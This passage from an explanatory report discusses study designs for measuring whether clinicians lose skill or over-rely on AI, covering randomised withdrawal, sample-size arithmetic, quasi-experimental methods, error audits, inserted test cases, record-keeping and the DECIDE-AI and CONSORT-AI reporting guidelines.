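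Staff who know the schedule could also book difficult patients on AI-on days, so the computer should choose those days only after staff have made the appointments. The Japanese hospital in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* varied AI use by room instead of by day, but did not randomise patients between rooms.

In a randomised withdrawal study, clinicians use AI for a year or more, and then researchers choose some of them at random to work without it. The difference in performance between the two groups shows how much the AI still helps people who are used to it. It doesn't show that their skill has declined, because clinicians whose skill is intact could also perform worse without the AI's help.

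To test whether reliance effects persist, researchers should randomise clinicians to a year with or without AI, then have everyone work without it. Any difference between the groups then comes from the year of exposure. If former users do worse in the first week but catch up by the sixth, they had probably stopped searching actively and soon resumed. If the gap remains after three months, lost skill is a more likely explanation.

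Clinicians will notice that the AI is off and may try harder, which would hide some of the decline. Withdrawing the AI is also hard to justify if it clearly helps patients. A gentler approach is to turn it off for a few cases every month. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* recommends periodic measurements of this kind, on cases comparable to those the clinician handled with AI support.

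### How many clinicians a study needs

Take the trial in which half the clinicians spend a year with AI, half work without it, and then everyone works unaided. Researchers want to detect a fall in adenoma detection from 28% to 22%, roughly the fall in the Polish study. They want an 80% chance of finding it if it is real, using the usual 5% significance threshold. If every colonoscopy were independent, the number in each group would be:

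Number per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.28 × 0.72 + 0.22 × 0.78) ÷ (0.28 − 0.22)² ≈ 813.

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much individual results vary.

But colonoscopies by the same endoscopist aren't independent. Some doctors find more adenomas than others in all their patients, so the twentieth patient of one doctor adds less information than the first patient of another. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number by a design effect:

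Design effect = 1 + (procedures per clinician − 1) × within-clinician correlation.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 Polish endoscopists performed 1,443 unaided colonoscopies, about 76 each. Suppose the correlation between outcomes of the same endoscopist's procedures is 0.02, which means that endoscopists' true detection rates vary with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The design effect is then 1 + 75 × 0.02 = 2.5, so each group needs about 2,033 procedures, or 27 clinicians.

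The correlation of 0.02 is an assumption. If it were 0.05, each group would need 51 clinicians. The size of the fall affects the number needed even more. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% would take about 112 clinicians per group, with the correlation still at 0.02.

Recording more procedures per clinician only slightly reduces the number of clinicians needed. If each clinician performed 152 procedures instead of 76, each group would still need 22 clinicians, and no number of procedures would bring that below 17. Long studies therefore need many clinicians, with extra ones to replace those who leave. Measuring every clinician's detection rate before the trial would reduce the number needed, because researchers could then adjust for earlier differences between clinicians.

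Wyatt points out that laboratory tests can supply the data for such calculations. These tests can suggest how large the initial effect will be, but not how much of it will persist.

### When nobody can randomise

An interrupted time series uses many measurements from before and after clinicians start using AI. Researchers estimate the earlier trend, extend it, and check whether later results depart from it. Two years of monthly data on each side could show whether detection was already falling before AI was introduced, and whether it then dropped suddenly, declined gradually or recovered. The Polish study compared two periods of about three months each, which can't distinguish these patterns.

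An interrupted time series can give misleading results if something else changes at the same time, and Poland's suspension of screening might have had this effect even with monthly data. Researchers should also choose their main measure in advance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the share of patients with at least one adenoma fell significantly in Poland, but the number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not.

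A difference-in-differences study adds a comparison with sites that did not adopt AI. Suppose unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at hospitals that adopted AI and from 28% to 25% at hospitals that did not. The estimated effect of AI is a fall of 3 percentage points, because detection also fell by 3 points at the hospitals without it. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. That assumption fails if a hospital buys AI because its workload is rising fast, or if a comparison hospital buys a different program.

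Staggered adoption creates another problem because some standard analyses use early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. If early adopters are gradually becoming more reliant on AI, the AI is changing the comparison group, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Researchers should compare each new adopter only with sites that have not yet adopted. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout in their pulmonary embolism data to estimate how AI affects radiologists' diagnostic skill. They also plan to use the nearly random assignment of scans to radiologists, which should make radiologists easier to compare.

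### Finding the AI's own errors

The designs above can show whether patients continue to benefit, but they may not show how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong. An audit examines those responses by collecting the AI's real errors and checking what the clinician decided in each case. Researchers repeat the audit every year to see whether clinicians accept a larger share of the errors.

The AI errors that clinicians accepted are the hardest to find, as in the pulmonary embolism study. The AI read the first scans of 35,896 patients in that study, but only 1,375 of them (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days, and they were probably sicker than the rest. An audit should therefore have experts who haven't seen the AI's or the clinician's answer re-examine a random sample of all cases, including those where the two agreed.

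The AI's errors are also rare, so each audit needs many cases. An update may remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, which clinicians find harder to reject. Over-reliance would then seem to grow even if clinicians checked as carefully as before. Researchers can test for this by showing other clinicians the cases the AI got wrong each year, without its advice. If those clinicians also make more mistakes each year, the cases have become harder.

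### Planting errors in live care

Researchers could collect errors much faster by planting them in the AI's advice, as they do in the laboratory. In routine care, this would mean deliberately giving doctors false information about real patients. A false mark could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and hiding a correct one could delay cancer treatment. Hiding a correct mark is worse than switching the program off, because a doctor who knows it is off will not take the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is wrong.

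Researchers could reduce the danger by revealing a planted error before the decision takes effect, but a doctor might phone the patient first, or the correction might not appear on the screen. Clinicians who learn that researchers tampered with the software may also start to reject its correct warnings, which would harm patients who were never part of the study. These risks seem too great when other methods can answer the question.

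Avoiding the question also carries risks. In a letter quoted by HealthExec, the group behind DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline discussed below, argues that going straight to large trials without first testing how an algorithm influences people's decisions exposes many patients to an unknown risk and is "ethically unacceptable". This argument supports small, closely supervised studies of the algorithm's real advice, but it doesn't justify giving clinicians made-up wrong advice.

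Mixing past cases into the worklist is safer. Evans and colleagues did this in their study of rare cancers, and their precautions would suit a study of AI. They obtained the radiologists' consent, gave each old mammogram an invented name and a suitable history, and blocked it from official reporting. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, a message revealed that it was a test case, so nobody tried to recall an invented patient.

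To test whether reliance persists, researchers could insert a few past mammograms that the AI misread into radiologists' routine work every month for two years, with the AI's advice shown as usual. Inserting others with the AI's output hidden would measure unaided skill. Radiologists would read these mammograms among those of ordinary patients, and the researchers would already know the right answers.

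Each radiologist in that study saw only seven or eight inserted cases, far too few to show a change in one person. Adding more cases takes time from real patients and may alter the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested inserted "catch" cases in simulated screening. In the first of two experiments, people changed how readily they reported a tumour, but neither experiment gave convincing evidence that they became better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Researchers also can't insert a past patient into a colonoscopy list or a hospital ward, and a test scan in an emergency queue could delay treatment for someone with a real clot. Inserting cases suits screening best, because radiologists often read the images hours or days later.

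Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use inserted cases as a routine quality check. That would spread the cost over many years and produce the long records that studies of reliance lack.

### A minimum record for each case

A hospital that keeps a few extra details from the day it installs AI can answer many of these questions later.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The clinician's first judgement, where possible | Shows whether the advice changed the decision |
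| The AI's output as the clinician saw it, and the software version | Separates a change in clinicians from an update |
| The final decision, including treatment | A click to accept an alert may not lead to any treatment |
| The date, and the times of the advice and the decision | Shows how long the clinician has used the AI, and whether the advice came in time |
| The later diagnosis, from a source independent of the AI | Separates learning from deference |

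The hospital also needs to record a code for each clinician and whether the AI was on. Without the code, staff turnover can look like a change in behaviour.

The clinician's first judgement is the hardest item to collect, because recording it takes time and asking for it can change the final decision. Wyatt's list of biases includes a checklist effect, in which filling in a structured form can improve decisions even when the software adds nothing. Asking for a first judgement in only a small random sample of cases would limit both problems, and comparing those cases with the rest would show how much asking changes decisions.

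### What the reporting guidelines ask for

DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are guidelines for reporting studies of clinical AI, and they do not specify how long a study should last. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies with real patients, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) consulted 151 experts to develop DECIDE-AI, which they published in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Researchers who follow it report how they trained the users, how much the users worked with the AI, when the software changed, and how often and why users disagreed with the AI. The guideline also covers learning curves, which plot performance against experience, but researchers can satisfy that item by explaining why they did not measure them.

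The experts discussed an item on how users' trust changes over time. They thought these changes were important for planning training and for deciding when a trial should start collecting data, but left the item out because clinical AI had no accepted measure of trust. A comparison group is also optional, which is reasonable for a small early study, but a learning curve without one can't show whether the AI caused the improvement.

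*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting trials. Researchers should state the software version and any changes during the trial, explain how the software's output contributed to decisions, and describe any analysis of its errors or justify not doing one. The guideline excludes systems that keep learning from new data during use, because the experts who developed it found no tangible examples in healthcare at the time.

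The standard checklist already includes the dates of recruitment and follow-up. But neither it nor CONSORT-AI covers how long each clinician had used the AI, whether the effect changed during the trial, or how clinicians performed when the AI was off. A trial lasting two weeks could therefore comply fully with both. Adding an item on each clinician's months of use, with results broken down by months of use, would take researchers little extra work if they kept the record above.

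New reporting items would help only if researchers followed them. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI and found that the typical trial met 90% of the guideline's recommendations. But trials often omitted some details, including the software version.

### Trials that could provide answers

According to HMP Global Learning Network, the Polish centres took part in a randomised trial called Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention (ACCEPT). Only some of the trial's colonoscopies used AI, so its data could show whether unaided detection stayed low beyond the first three months. For that, the researchers would need to publish the unaided results over time, ideally alongside results from centres that never had AI.

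The University of Maryland's stepped-wedge trial of two hospital risk scores could show whether the benefit of alerts changes during the rollout. It could reveal over-reliance only if its researchers also checked how staff treated patients whom the scores wrongly classed as low risk.

Nobody seems to have published or announced a trial that randomly withdraws AI from clinicians after long use, though a trial registry may list one. Hospitals that plan to replace a program or let its licence lapse could run such a trial cheaply by switching the program off for clinicians in random order.
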